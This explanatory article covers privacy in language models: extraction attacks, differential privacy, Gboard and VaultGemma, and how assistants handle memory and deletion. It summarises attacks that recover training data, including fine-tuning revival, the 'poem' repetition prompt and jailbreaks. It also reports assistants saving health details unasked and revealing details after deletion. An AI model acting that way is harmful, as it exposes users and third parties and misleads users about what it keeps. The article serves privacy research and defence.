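A model can still store a personal detail that it no longer produces. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) showed that further fine-tuning can bring such details back, even if the attacker has no real personal data to train on.

Researchers took 3,000 email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron, matched each with a name and trained models on the pairs. They then trained the models on unrelated text, which made them worse at recalling the addresses. An attacker asked a weakened model for people's addresses, kept the 50 answers with the lowest loss without checking whether they were right, and trained a new LoRA adapter on them.

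This improved recall of 100 test addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points across all six models. In GPT-2 Medium, recall rose from 42% to 63%. It still reached 57% when the attacker asked only about made-up people who weren't in the original data, so the attack doesn't depend on the model training on the right answers.

The most convincing evidence comes from a control in which Li and colleagues attached the same adapters to a GPT-2 Medium model that had never trained on the 100 test addresses. That model got 13% right both with and without the adapters, so the adapters must have brought out something the first model had learned from the addresses.

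The 13% also partly reflects how easy some addresses were to guess, because the team had derived the names from the addresses. When they replaced the addresses with random strings, the attack recovered far less. That is somewhat reassuring for Tom, whose phone number has no connection to his name. The attack also gained almost nothing after the team used a method designed to make a model forget particular data, although the model could still produce some of the addresses.

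The largest model tested had four billion parameters. The attacker needed to see token probabilities and fine-tune the model, which anyone who downloads an open model can do. A company that publishes a model trained on chats therefore can't rely only on testing it before release, because customers may later fine-tune it in ways that bring back details from those chats.

### Production models

The best-known extraction of training data from a commercial chatbot dates from 2023, when a team led by Milad Nasr told ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" endlessly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model stopped behaving like a chatbot after several hundred repetitions, which made the extraction possible. The method mattered because companies train chatbots to answer questions, so the standard methods for getting a model to continue its training text seldom work on them.

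Researchers have since found other ways around that training. In 2024, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr described recovering pieces of New York Times articles by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public API. Cooper, who worked with them on the research, adds that some production models have memorized very large amounts of copyrighted text. Attackers have extracted it by fine-tuning and with jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

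In 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* made one of the strongest recent claims, reporting that fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper argues that this figure isn't valid evidence of memorization. The figure includes matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, which could have given away some of the wording. But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, as genuine.

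The dispute matters for privacy because the most harmful facts in a chat are often as short as those five-word matches. If a chatbot writes that someone called Tom takes lithium, the best way to tell whether this came from Mara's chat is to compare the chatbot with a model that wasn't trained on that chat, like the control in Li and colleagues' experiment.

The 2023 attack recovered text from the public web, including some people's contact details, and the later results involve published books and news articles. Popular texts may appear many times in the training data, while Mara's chat may appear only once. Researchers can also check a model's output against a public text, but an outsider has no copy of Mara's chat to check against. If a stranger got Tom's number out of ChatGPT, they might not realize it was real. Even if they called it and Tom answered, they couldn't be sure the number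 came from a user's chat rather than a web page.

OpenAI could run a much better test, because it has both the chats and the weights. It could measure how often its models complete phone numbers from users' conversations, and compare that rate with the rate for a model trained without those conversations. Outside researchers have to build their own small models and train them on conversations with invented people. As a result, the best measurements come from tests that give the attacker advantages a stranger typing questions into ChatGPT doesn't have, namely a small set of conversations, several training passes and access to probabilities.

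The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that users' chats are safe in the weights. In the two public incidents described earlier, involving Lee Luda and the ChatGPT images of September 2026, the private material apparently came from stored copies. Such leaks are easier to confirm because investigators can match the leaked material to a message or file the company still has.

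## Limiting what training can retain

A company can protect the people in its training data by removing personal details from conversations before training, and by changing the training step so that no single message or person has much influence on the weights. Filtering takes few resources and removes many obvious details, but only a change to the training step can put a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from the weights.

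### Cleaning the conversations first

Blanking out every private detail in Mara's message would leave "my brother … takes …", which teaches a model very little. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces each detail with a label that gives its type, such as NAME 1 or PHONE 1, so the sentence still makes sense. The method is designed for assistants that keep external memory on a company's servers. A small model on the user's device finds the details, and the device stores the originals and puts them back into the assistant's replies. Performance fell by no more than 1.6% across the memory systems tested. A company could label its training data in a similar way, but the model might then write placeholders in its own replies, as Furukawa and Oprea's model learned to do.

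Software can recognize a phone number by its format, but much of what identifies Tom has no fixed format. Suppose Mara also mentioned that her brother plays the organ at a church in a small town and has regular blood tests for his medication. Even with his name, his number and the word "lithium" removed, a neighbor could recognize him and a doctor might guess the drug. Chen and colleagues treat some background details as identifying because they are "weak individually yet highly linkable in combination". A filter strict enough to remove Tom's job, town and blood tests would also remove much of what makes the message worth training on. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies to support its view that simple anonymization protects people too little.

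Removing duplicates, the other common precaution, also leaves gaps. Some software removes only exact copies, and some also finds texts that differ by a few words. Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, used the second kind to keep two training sets from overlapping. Neither kind would catch Tom's number in Mara's twenty different letters. The company would have to search for details that recur in otherwise different messages, and it would still miss a fact Mara words differently each time.

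### Differential privacy

A filter requires someone to decide in advance which details are private. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much a whole record can influence the model, whatever the record contains. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006.

The definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular record. Training involves chance, so a training program, A, could produce many different models from the same data. The program is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models:

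Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases that break this limit.

Let S be the set of models that correctly complete "Tom's number is", and suppose the number has seven unknown digits. Training without Mara's message would produce such a model by luck about once in ten million. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so her message can raise the chance to at most 7.4 in ten million, plus δ. If ε is 10, the limit rises to about 1 in 450. If both ε and δ were zero, no message could make a difference, so the model would learn nothing from the data.

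Developers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the data, according to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026). A larger δ would allow obvious privacy violations. If δ equaled one divided by the number of people, for example, a program could publish one randomly chosen person's record in full and still satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

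The guarantee also covers anything people do with the model later, as long as they don't use the original data again. It therefore covers attacks not yet invented, as well as the fine-tuning attack in *Sleeping Secrets*, which can revive details a model no longer produces. But the privacy loss adds up each time a company trains on the same data. If it trains a new model on Mara's chat every month with an ε of 1, simply adding the ε values gives 12 after a year.

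Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning that lithium treats bipolar disorder, since thousands of other texts contain that fact. It also doesn't protect the transcripts the company stores for training.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which Martin Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. It changes the ordinary training step as follows:

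1. The training program draws a random batch of B examples.
2. It computes a separate gradient, g, for each example.
3. It clips each gradient, which means shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit, C: clipped g = g ÷ max(1, length of g ÷ C).
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every number in the total, and divides by B.
5. It uses this noisy average to update the weights.
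6. It adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, so that the developers can stop before ε exceeds their limit.

Suppose C and σ are both 1 and the batch contains 1,000 messages. Tom's number is hard to predict, so Mara's message might have a gradient of length 20, which clipping reduces to 1. If all 1,000 messages push the weights toward opening a letter with a greeting, their combined push can be as large as 1,000, and noise of about 1 hardly affects it. Only Mara's message pushes toward Tom's number. Its push is at most 1, about the same size as the noise, so it is hard to distinguish from the noise.

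Clipping without noise limits each message's influence but doesn't satisfy the definition of differential privacy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* includes a clipping-only version of training to separate the effects of clipping and noise. Other training settings, such as the heavy dropout that Ran and colleagues tested, can also make attacks harder without giving a guarantee.

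Choosing batches at random also lowers the privacy loss from each step, because an observer can't know whether a particular step used Mara's message. However, many developers shuffle the data and work through it in order because that is faster. Charles and colleagues did this in their own experiments, but they warn against doing so when reporting guarantees for real private data, because shuffling can give less privacy than calculated.

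### Protecting a message or a person

A value of ε means little unless the developers state what counts as one record. Ganesh and Charles (2025) point out in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most research on private training protects one example at a time. But someone who uses an assistant every day may have hundreds of messages in the training data.

Suppose the guarantee has an ε of 0.5 per message. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, a user with 100 messages gets a bound of 100 × 0.5 = 50. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, her messages could make an almost impossible result nearly certain without violating the bound, so it guarantees her almost no protection. A nonzero δ also grows with the number of messages. By the general rule in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues,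 2024), even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ per message would rise above 1 for this user, and the formula would then set no limit.

Per-message protection also gives the weakest guarantee to the people who contribute the most text. In the Enron emails that Chua and colleagues used, half the senders had no more than two emails, while one had 5,049.

Per-user protection instead defines D and D′ as datasets that differ by everything one user contributed. Developers can provide it by capping the number of examples from each user, then running ordinary DP-SGD with enough extra noise to mask that many examples. Charles and colleagues made this more practical by calculating the privacy loss more exactly. In their calculations, ε rises roughly in proportion to the cap, whereas under earlier general methods it rose exponentially.

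Alternatively, the program can draw a random batch of users, average each user's gradients, and clip that average. Mara's hundred messages then have no more influence on a step than another user's single message. Charles and colleagues compared the two methods by fine-tuning a model with 350 million parameters on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Drawing users worked at least as well as capping examples in every setting, and both methods were better than not fine-tuning.

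Even per-user protection may not be enough for Tom. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that such protection can fail when several users share a secret. If Mara, her mother and the friend all mention Tom's lithium, a guarantee with an ε of 1 per user gives Tom only an ε of about 3. The company can't easily correct for this, because it doesn't know which messages are about him.

### The cost in accuracy

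Noise makes a model worse at its task. Chua and colleagues measured this by fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model on the Enron emails with LoRA, protecting each sender. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The middle column omits δ.

| ε per sender | Most that one sender's emails can multiply a probability | Perplexity |
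|---|---|---|
| No protection | No limit | 18.6 |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 28.3 |
| 3 | 20 times | 31.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 33.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 35.1 |

Adding even weak protection causes more than half of the loss in quality. Lowering ε from 8 to 0.5 then makes the privacy guarantee far stronger, with a smaller additional loss.

The loss of accuracy from differential privacy also depends on the task. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) trained models to judge how two sentences relate. With an ε of 6.7, their best model scored 87.8%, compared with 90.2% without differential privacy. That task relies on general patterns, which many examples share.

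Specific facts are harder to learn under differential privacy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of them on AI products and models that appeared after its original training. They asked it to write articles on those subjects and checked its claims against the Wikipedia articles. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct. This fell to 33.8% with an ε of 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8, slightly below the 32.9% the model scored before fine-tuning. The protection covered only 512 tokens at a time, so protecting all of a user's data would probably reduce accuracy further.

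The privately trained models made up false statements rather than simply leaving out what they had failed to learn. Such a model might not reveal that Tom takes lithium, but it could say he takes some other drug. Perplexity can fail to reflect this problem, since the private models often had better perplexity than the ordinary one while getting more facts wrong.

Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact has to appear several times before a privately trained model learns it. With strict privacy settings, the models didn't learn even the facts repeated most often in the tests. This helps protect Tom's phone number, but it is a drawback when a company wants its assistant to learn something new and uncommon.

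### Gboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the best-known product that trains on private text with a formal privacy guarantee. Its models suggest the next word as people type. Google trains them by federated learning, which keeps the typed text on users' phones. In each round, the server sends the current model to thousands of phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's text, clips the resulting change to the weights and sends back only that change. The server sums the changes, adds noise and updates the shared model.

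Even if the text never leaves the phone, a change to the weights can reveal the words that produced it. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) showed how to reconstruct typed words, and even their order, from federated training of Gboard's next-word model. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by using cryptography so that the server sees only the sum of many phones' changes. But it slows training, and by early 2024 Google reported using it for only the Spanish model in Spain and the English model in the United States. Users of the other models had to trust Google not to inspect individual changes. Even with secure aggregation, users rely on Google to add the noise.

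*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training settings Google used. At least 6,500 phones took part in each round, and the noise had a standard deviation seven times the clipping limit. Phones take part only while they are charging and on an unmetered network, so Google can't draw the random batches that DP-SGD's accounting normally assumes. It instead uses DP-FTRL, a related algorithm that doesn't need them. DP-FTRL gives a better privacy guarantee when each phone takes part less often, so a timer keeps phones from rejoining too soon.

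In February 2024, Xu and Zhang reported in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that Google had launched more than 30 on-device language models trained with differential privacy. The models' ε ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The Brazilian Portuguese model had one of the strongest privacy guarantees. Google trained it over 14 days in 2,000 rounds, with more than 12,000 phones in each round and no phone taking part more than twice.

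The guarantee covers everything that one device contributes, so it protects all of a user's text only if they type on a single device. Xu and Zhang call an ε of about 10 reasonable and an ε of 1 strong. An ε of 10 is a weak worst-case guarantee because it allows one device's text to multiply the probability of a training outcome by up to about 22,000. Xu and Zhang note, however, that tests suggest such models leak less than the bound permits.

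In five European languages, the models trained with differential privacy predicted words 8–12% more accurately than the simpler models they replaced. In American English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, they performed about as well as neural networks trained without differential privacy.

But Gboard's next-word models are small enough for phones to train, with only a few million parameters. Google could also draw on 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices for each model, and larger groups generally allowed stronger privacy guarantees. A chatbot's model is too large for an ordinary phone to train this way. Xu and Zhang suggest that secure hardware on servers could allow much larger models.

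### VaultGemma

If a company uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, it protects only the fine-tuning data, and the model can still reveal what it memorized during its first training run. Google used DP-SGD throughout that first run for VaultGemma, an open model with one billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports a guarantee with an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 770 words, which may contain part of a document or several short ones. The guarantee doesn't cover all of a person's text, or even all of a long document. Google also repeated some documents up to seven times to give more weight to better sources. Each copy of a sequence counts as a separate unit, so by the general rule, a text that fills seven sequences has a bound of 14.

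Google tested for memorization by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50. Google found no exact or close copies, while every earlier Gemma model it tested had produced some. This is encouraging, but a test for 50-token copies would miss shorter ones, such as a phone number.

VaultGemma is much less capable than ordinary models of its size. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. Google says its overall usefulness is comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training raised the rate of false statements more in VaultGemma than in their fine-tuned models. Their September 2026 study and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) both still use VaultGemma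 as their example of a privately pretrained model.

A company may not need to train a whole model privately to protect users' chats. If the chats appear only in fine-tuning, private fine-tuning covers them, and the rest of the model can keep its ordinary quality.

### Attacks on privately fine-tuned models

The guarantee is a worst-case limit, so researchers also measure how much privately trained models leak in practice. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked fine-tuned versions of several small open models, mainly Pythia 1B. Their data included SAMSum, a collection of short chats.

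In the membership inference tests, the strongest attacker had a shadow model, a second model trained in the same way on a different part of the same collection. A weaker attacker had only the original model for comparison. The table shows each attacker's AUC, averaged over four fine-tuning methods and two collections unlike the model's original training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

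| Attack | No protection | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow model, average | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Shadow model, LoRA on SAMSum | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Original model only, average | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Weak protection stopped an attacker who had only the original model, but a company's own engineers, or anyone with similar conversations to train on, could mount a stronger attack. The strongest attack worked slightly better when the fine-tuning data resembled the original training data, with an average AUC of 0.78 at an ε of 8. LoRA generally gave the best balance between privacy and quality.

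Marek and colleagues conclude that effective protection needs an ε of about 0.1 or less, but their average AUC of 0.61 at that level is higher than the guarantee should allow. When δ is close to zero, the definition limits the AUC of any membership test to e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 for an ε of 0.1. The shadow model may be responsible, because its own training could help the attacker recognize texts that the target model never saw. Chance or a fault in the privacy accounting could also explain the result. This discrepancy weakens the evidence for such a strict setting, but not the warning about an ε of 8, which allows an AUC of up to 0.9997.

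The team also planted artificial strings in the data and measured their exposure. With an ε of 0.1, the results were close to guessing.

### Why an adapter can't hide its own user's facts

Per-user differential privacy hides one person's influence among many people's data, but a personal adapter is trained on data from only one person. If D contains all of Mara's conversations and nothing else, then D′, which leaves out her data, is empty. An adapter with a strong guarantee would have to be almost indistinguishable from one trained on no data, so it could retain almost nothing about her.

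Without Mara's data, an adapter has a one in ten million chance of giving Tom's seven digits correctly. Under the formula, training on her data can raise that chance to 90% only if e^ε is at least nine million, which requires an ε of at least 16. An adapter that reliably gives Mara the number will also give it to anyone else who has the file and can run it with the original model.

Differential privacy can protect individual messages, so an adapter could learn habits that appear in hundreds of Mara's messages while revealing little about any one of them. But this would largely prevent it from remembering things she said only once, which people expect a personal assistant to do. The developers would also have to apply the guarantee to each original message rather than to each dialogue generated from it. Dennis and colleagues' pipeline writes 40 to 60 dialogues about each fact, so an ε of 0.5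 per dialogue would give a bound of 20 to 30 for the fact.

The company therefore has to protect a personal adapter mainly by controlling access to the file, for example by encrypting it or keeping it on Mara's own device. It could also keep the most sensitive details out of the weights by replacing them with labels like those in *MemPrivacy*. The adapter would learn only that Tom's number is PHONE 1, and Mara's device would keep the real number in a separate table. Someone who stole only the adapter would get the label, and Mara could find and erase the number in the table.

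## Deletion when each user's memory is kept separate

A company can delete one person's information most easily when that information is stored separately from everyone else's, in external memory or a per-user adapter. But assistants often retain information that their users have deleted. Erasing an adapter also removes everything in it, which is usually more than the user wants.

### Memories nobody asked for

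Before Mara can delete a note about Tom, she has to know that it exists. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT comes to save such notes. They recruited 80 regular users, who requested copies of their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR and donated them. The histories contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the users, along with the message that led to each one.

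Only 84 of these memories, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory". ChatGPT saved the other 96% without such a request. The real share of requested memories may be somewhat higher, because the search terms that Dash and colleagues list are in English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

Of the memories, 28% contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained special category data, most often about health. ChatGPT had saved at least one special category memory for 54% of participants, even though OpenAI's policy was that it shouldn't save sensitive information unless the user asks. These figures are rough because GPT-4o did the labeling, and its labels matched the researchers' own only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. The 28% may also be too low legally, since nearly any note in Mara's account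 relates to Mara, an identifiable person.

Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had written. At that rate, a user with fifty memories could expect about eight that weren't. A memory that Mara herself takes lithium would be one of these, and she would have to find it before she could correct it.

### What assistants still know after deletion

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou tested the delete buttons in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot, for *FORGETMENOT*, published in November 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal details each, such as a passport number and a medical condition, and chose values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess. In June and July they entered these details into free accounts. In some chats they mentioned the details in passing, for example while asking for help with a letter.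 In others they pasted in a document that contained the details and phrases such as "remember this", then asked for help with the document.

They deleted the information in two stages. First they erased the chat history but left the saved memories. Then they erased the saved memories too and waited 48 hours. After each stage they asked for every detail directly ("Do you remember my …?") and also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the detail.

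When only the ordinary chats were erased, ChatGPT still revealed or listed 67 of the 83 details, but its memory page showed just 33. Gemini's answers revealed 28 details and Copilot's revealed 33, though their memory pages showed none. Claude came closest to showing everything it had kept, with 21 details on its page and 21 in its answers to direct questions. A user who finds nothing about her brother on the memory page therefore can't assume that the assistant has kept nothing about him.

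The next table shows how often a direct question produced the correct detail before and after the second stage. The two approximate figures for Replika follow from the averages that Jarin and colleagues give for all five assistants.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats: only chats deleted | Ordinary chats: everything deleted | Pasted documents: only chats deleted | Pasted documents: everything deleted |
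|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

Across all question types, the average after full deletion ranged from 2.1% for Claude to 17.8% for ChatGPT. The details that came back included a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and the approval of a work visa, which an assistant would be unlikely to guess.

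Other answers may have been guesses. ChatGPT also got some users' relationship status and alcohol use right, but those questions have only a few likely answers. To separate guessing from memory, the researchers would need to ask the same questions from a new account that had never received the details, and they report no such control. Some of the results are also hard to explain. Copilot's rate barely changed after one deletion and almost vanished after another, though the procedure was the same. Gemini's fell to zero after the ordinary chats, even though its option for deleting memories was unavailable and the team could only delete its chats again. Perhaps deletion sometimes takes longer than 48 hours, or works only some of the time. The audit is good evidence that deletion can fail, but it used only two invented people, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

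Phone numbers and other identifiers came back much less often than health or life events, but the assistants had also saved fewer of them. The details were mostly about the account holder, so the results are weak evidence of how well an assistant forgets details about other people, such as a user's brother.

Deleting a memory also doesn't remove information that has already left the account. Jarin and colleagues gave Gemini access to email and used prompts designed to make it reveal its stored memories. Its emails disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once, though none of those details appeared in the conversation. If an assistant mentions Tom's lithium in an email to his landlord, Mara can delete the memory, but the landlord will still have the email.

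### Facts that survive in other messages

Even if the software erases exactly the messages Mara selects, the rest of the conversation may still reveal that Tom takes lithium. Suppose that after telling the assistant about the lithium, she asks what her friend should watch for. The assistant answers that Tom should drink enough water and keep his appointments for blood tests, and that shaking hands can be a warning sign. Mara later deletes her first message. The answer doesn't contain the word "lithium", but a doctor or a language model could probably identify the drug from it.

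*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) describes a demonstration from September 2026 in which a user said they lived in Paris and then deleted the messages that mentioned the city. Later answers still revealed where they lived. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but replies based on those prompts stayed in the chat. In Copilot, a fact deleted from the saved memories came back from the chat history. ChatGPT brought up a fact in the next exchange after the user had asked it to forget that fact. *Privacy Control in Conversational LLM Platforms* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which examined the controls on six platforms, describes control through ordinary-language requests like this as flexible but often ambiguous.

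Ohrimenko proposes a strict definition of deletion. Whenever the model writes a reply, any message in its input may have influenced that reply. Deleting a message m therefore means deleting everything in its dependence set:

Dep(m) = {m} together with Dep(m′) for every reply m′ that had m in its input

The definition is recursive, so it also covers replies that the information reached indirectly. If Mara's message was in the input for the advice about blood tests, and that advice was in the input for a later packing list, all three must be deleted.

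In an ordinary chatbot, deleting every reply that depended on a deleted message would erase nearly the whole conversation, because each input includes the earlier messages. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model only the past messages most similar to the new question, at most five in the experiments. It records which messages went into each reply. When the user deletes something, the software finds the matching messages and uses the record to find every reply that depended on them.

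In one test, each of 100 invented people told the assistant ten facts and later asked it to delete one. Before deletion, DeLLM answered every question about those facts correctly. Afterwards, it got 2.5% of the deleted facts right, close to the 1–1.7% for a model with no memory, while its accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%. An assistant with ordinary memory still got at least 96% of the deleted facts right, but the comparison is unfair because that assistant was instructed to erase facts on request and had no way to do it.

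A better comparison is a program that erases every message resembling the one the user wants deleted. Tested on 20 of the invented people, a strict version of this program missed messages that revealed the fact. A version loose enough to match DeLLM erased so much else that accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 25.8%.

Ohrimenko also used questions about invented authors. A model with no memory guessed about a third of the answers correctly, which shows how much the missing control could matter in the *FORGETMENOT* audit.

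DeLLM follows links from messages to replies but not between a user's own messages. If Mara later typed that Tom's blood test was on Thursday, the software would keep that sentence unless it resembled her deletion request. Ohrimenko tested only two small OpenAI models. To use DeLLM, companies would have to rebuild how their assistants select their input. A company could also meet the definition by hiding a message from the model without erasing it. That would stop the assistant from mentioning the lithium, but an employee, a court or a hacker could still get the text.

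### A folder of weights for each user

An adapter avoids the search for scattered messages, at least when the user wants everything gone. Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, a paper from Microsoft AI, designed a whole assistant around this advantage. The base model is frozen and serves everyone. Beside it are four shared LoRA adapters, called experts, which the team trained on material about security, programming, databases and general tasks. For each question, a small program called a router decides how much of each expert to use:

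W′ = W + w₁B₁A₁ + w₂B₂A₂ + w₃B₃A₃ + w₄B₄A₄

Here W is a weight matrix in the base model, each BA is one expert's change to W, and the four shares, w₁ to w₄, add up to one.

Everything specific to a user is in a separate folder of about 2–5 megabytes. One file shifts the router toward the subjects that person often asks about. If the router gives the security expert a share of 0.25 and Mara's score for security is 0.2, the software adds half of that score to get 0.35, then rescales the four shares to add up to one. Other files hold steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that the software adds to the model's intermediate results to change its answers in ways such as making them more formal or more technical. The last part is a personal LoRA adapter with a rank of only 4, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies while the base model and the experts stay frozen.

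Deleting a user's memory requires no retraining. The software first checks that the assistant behaves normally without the user's folder, then overwrites the folder with zeros, removes it and logs the deletion.

#### What the deletion check measures

The check compares two sets of answers to general questions. The first comes from the assistant with the user's folder unloaded, and the second is a saved set from the assistant without any personalization. The software counts how often each token appears in each set, and measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

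KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p ÷ q)

Here p is a token's frequency in the first set and q is its frequency in the second. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical. With only two tokens, split 50 to 50 in the first set and 25 to 75 in the second, it is about 0.14 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

Because a model picks its words partly at random, two sets of answers differ even when they come from the same system. Schneider and colleagues measured this noise at about 0.15 nats and counted a check as passed if the divergence was no more than twice that. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini passed 81.9% of 476 checks, and Llama 3.1 8B passed 89.2% of 490. They attribute the failures to answers that happened to vary unusually widely, "not residual user influence in the weights".

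That explanation is probably right, since the software hadn't loaded the user's folder in either case, but the team didn't test it. They could have run the same check on a system that had never had a user, to see whether 11–18% of those checks failed too. Random variation would also have to explain the average divergence of about 0.21 nats, which is higher than the measured noise.

The paper offers one more piece of evidence, that passes fall below 0.30 nats and failures above it with nothing ambiguous in between. However, the pass mark was itself about 0.30, so the results had to divide there. Moving the pass mark changes the pass rate smoothly:

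| Pass mark | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × noise | 23.9% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 × noise | 51.3% | 60.0% |
| 2 × noise | 81.9% | 89.2% |
| 3 × noise | 97.1% | 99.4% |

The pass rate therefore depends mostly on how strict the team chose to be. It also doesn't show whether the files are gone, because the check comes before the deletion. The check could catch software that loads a folder when it shouldn't, but not a second copy on another server. It would also probably miss a single leftover fact, since an assistant that still retained Tom's phone number would be unlikely to mention it when answering a general question about databases.

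#### The guarantee and its conditions

Schneider and colleagues correctly say that the guarantee comes from the structure of the system and that the check only confirms it. If Mara's data has changed only the files in her folder, erasing every copy of the folder completely removes the data's effect on the assistant, regardless of how many checks pass. Methods that alter shared weights after training can't offer this guarantee.

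But the argument depends on facts about the whole service that testing the model's answers cannot establish. The company must not have used Mara's chats in its ordinary training of the base model or the experts. It must also have erased the chats and the pairs of replies it used to train her adapter, or a later training run could put the same information back. An auditor would learn more by tracing where the software writes a user's data than by measuring divergence.

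The experiments add only a little to the argument. The four users were synthetic profiles of a security expert, a casual programmer, a data analyst and a general user. Each profile listed favorite subjects and style traits, and the team measured personalization partly by counting keywords. There was little sign of one user's profile affecting another's answers, but the team acknowledges that users with such separate interests are the easiest case for this test. Two security experts with different habits would be harder to keep apart. Deletion matters most for private facts, such as a brother's diagnosis, but the profiles included none, so the experiments don't show how well such a small adapter remembers them.

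### What a deletable adapter leaves unsolved

Mara is more likely to want the assistant to forget Tom's illness than to forget her entirely. Schneider and colleagues don't address this kind of partial deletion. To train a new adapter without that information, the company needs the rest of her training data. It also needs that data when it changes the base model, because every personal adapter in this design then has to be made again. For either purpose, the company has to store text that it might otherwise have been able to discard after training the adapter.

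Ohrimenko's problem also affects retraining. If the company leaves out Mara's message about lithium but trains on the assistant's advice about blood tests, the new adapter may still contain a strong clue to what she wrote. The company would need a record of which replies, lists of facts and practice dialogues came from the deleted message. It could reduce the computation needed for retraining by keeping one small adapter for each month of chats, but a fact that Mara mentioned in five months would then be in five adapters. Editing the trained adapter directly would be quicker, but as with shared weights, the edit might not remove everything.

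#### Inspection and correction

Mara can't read an adapter, so she would have to prompt the model to find out what the adapter holds. The *FORGETMENOT* audit shows that this can be unreliable even when the memory is text. Copilot's reply to a direct question was that it had no record of a user's birth date, but a different prompt revealed the date. With an adapter, the model could also make up an answer, and Mara would have no stored note to check it against.

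Correction is difficult for the same reason. If Tom stops taking lithium, the company can train the adapter on the new fact, but the old fact may remain recoverable. Correcting a written list of facts and training a new adapter from it would be safer. That list would be external memory, though, and a company that keeps a complete list has less need for the adapter.

#### Backups and theft

Overwriting a folder with zeros erases only one copy. Large services usually keep several, along with backups, and restoring an old backup could bring back an adapter the user thought was gone. Deletion can be slow even for ordinary text. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that, as of September 2025, Google could take two months to delete Gemini data and keep encrypted backups for six. A company could encrypt each user's folder with its own key and destroy that key when the user's data is deleted,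 which would make every encrypted copy unreadable at once.

Deletion wouldn't help if someone had already copied the user's folder in readable form. Schneider and colleagues warn that their design gathers what the system has learned about a person into one small, portable package. Both of their base models are free to download, so a thief could probably use the folder on their own computer. The researchers recommend requiring encryption and access controls in any real service.

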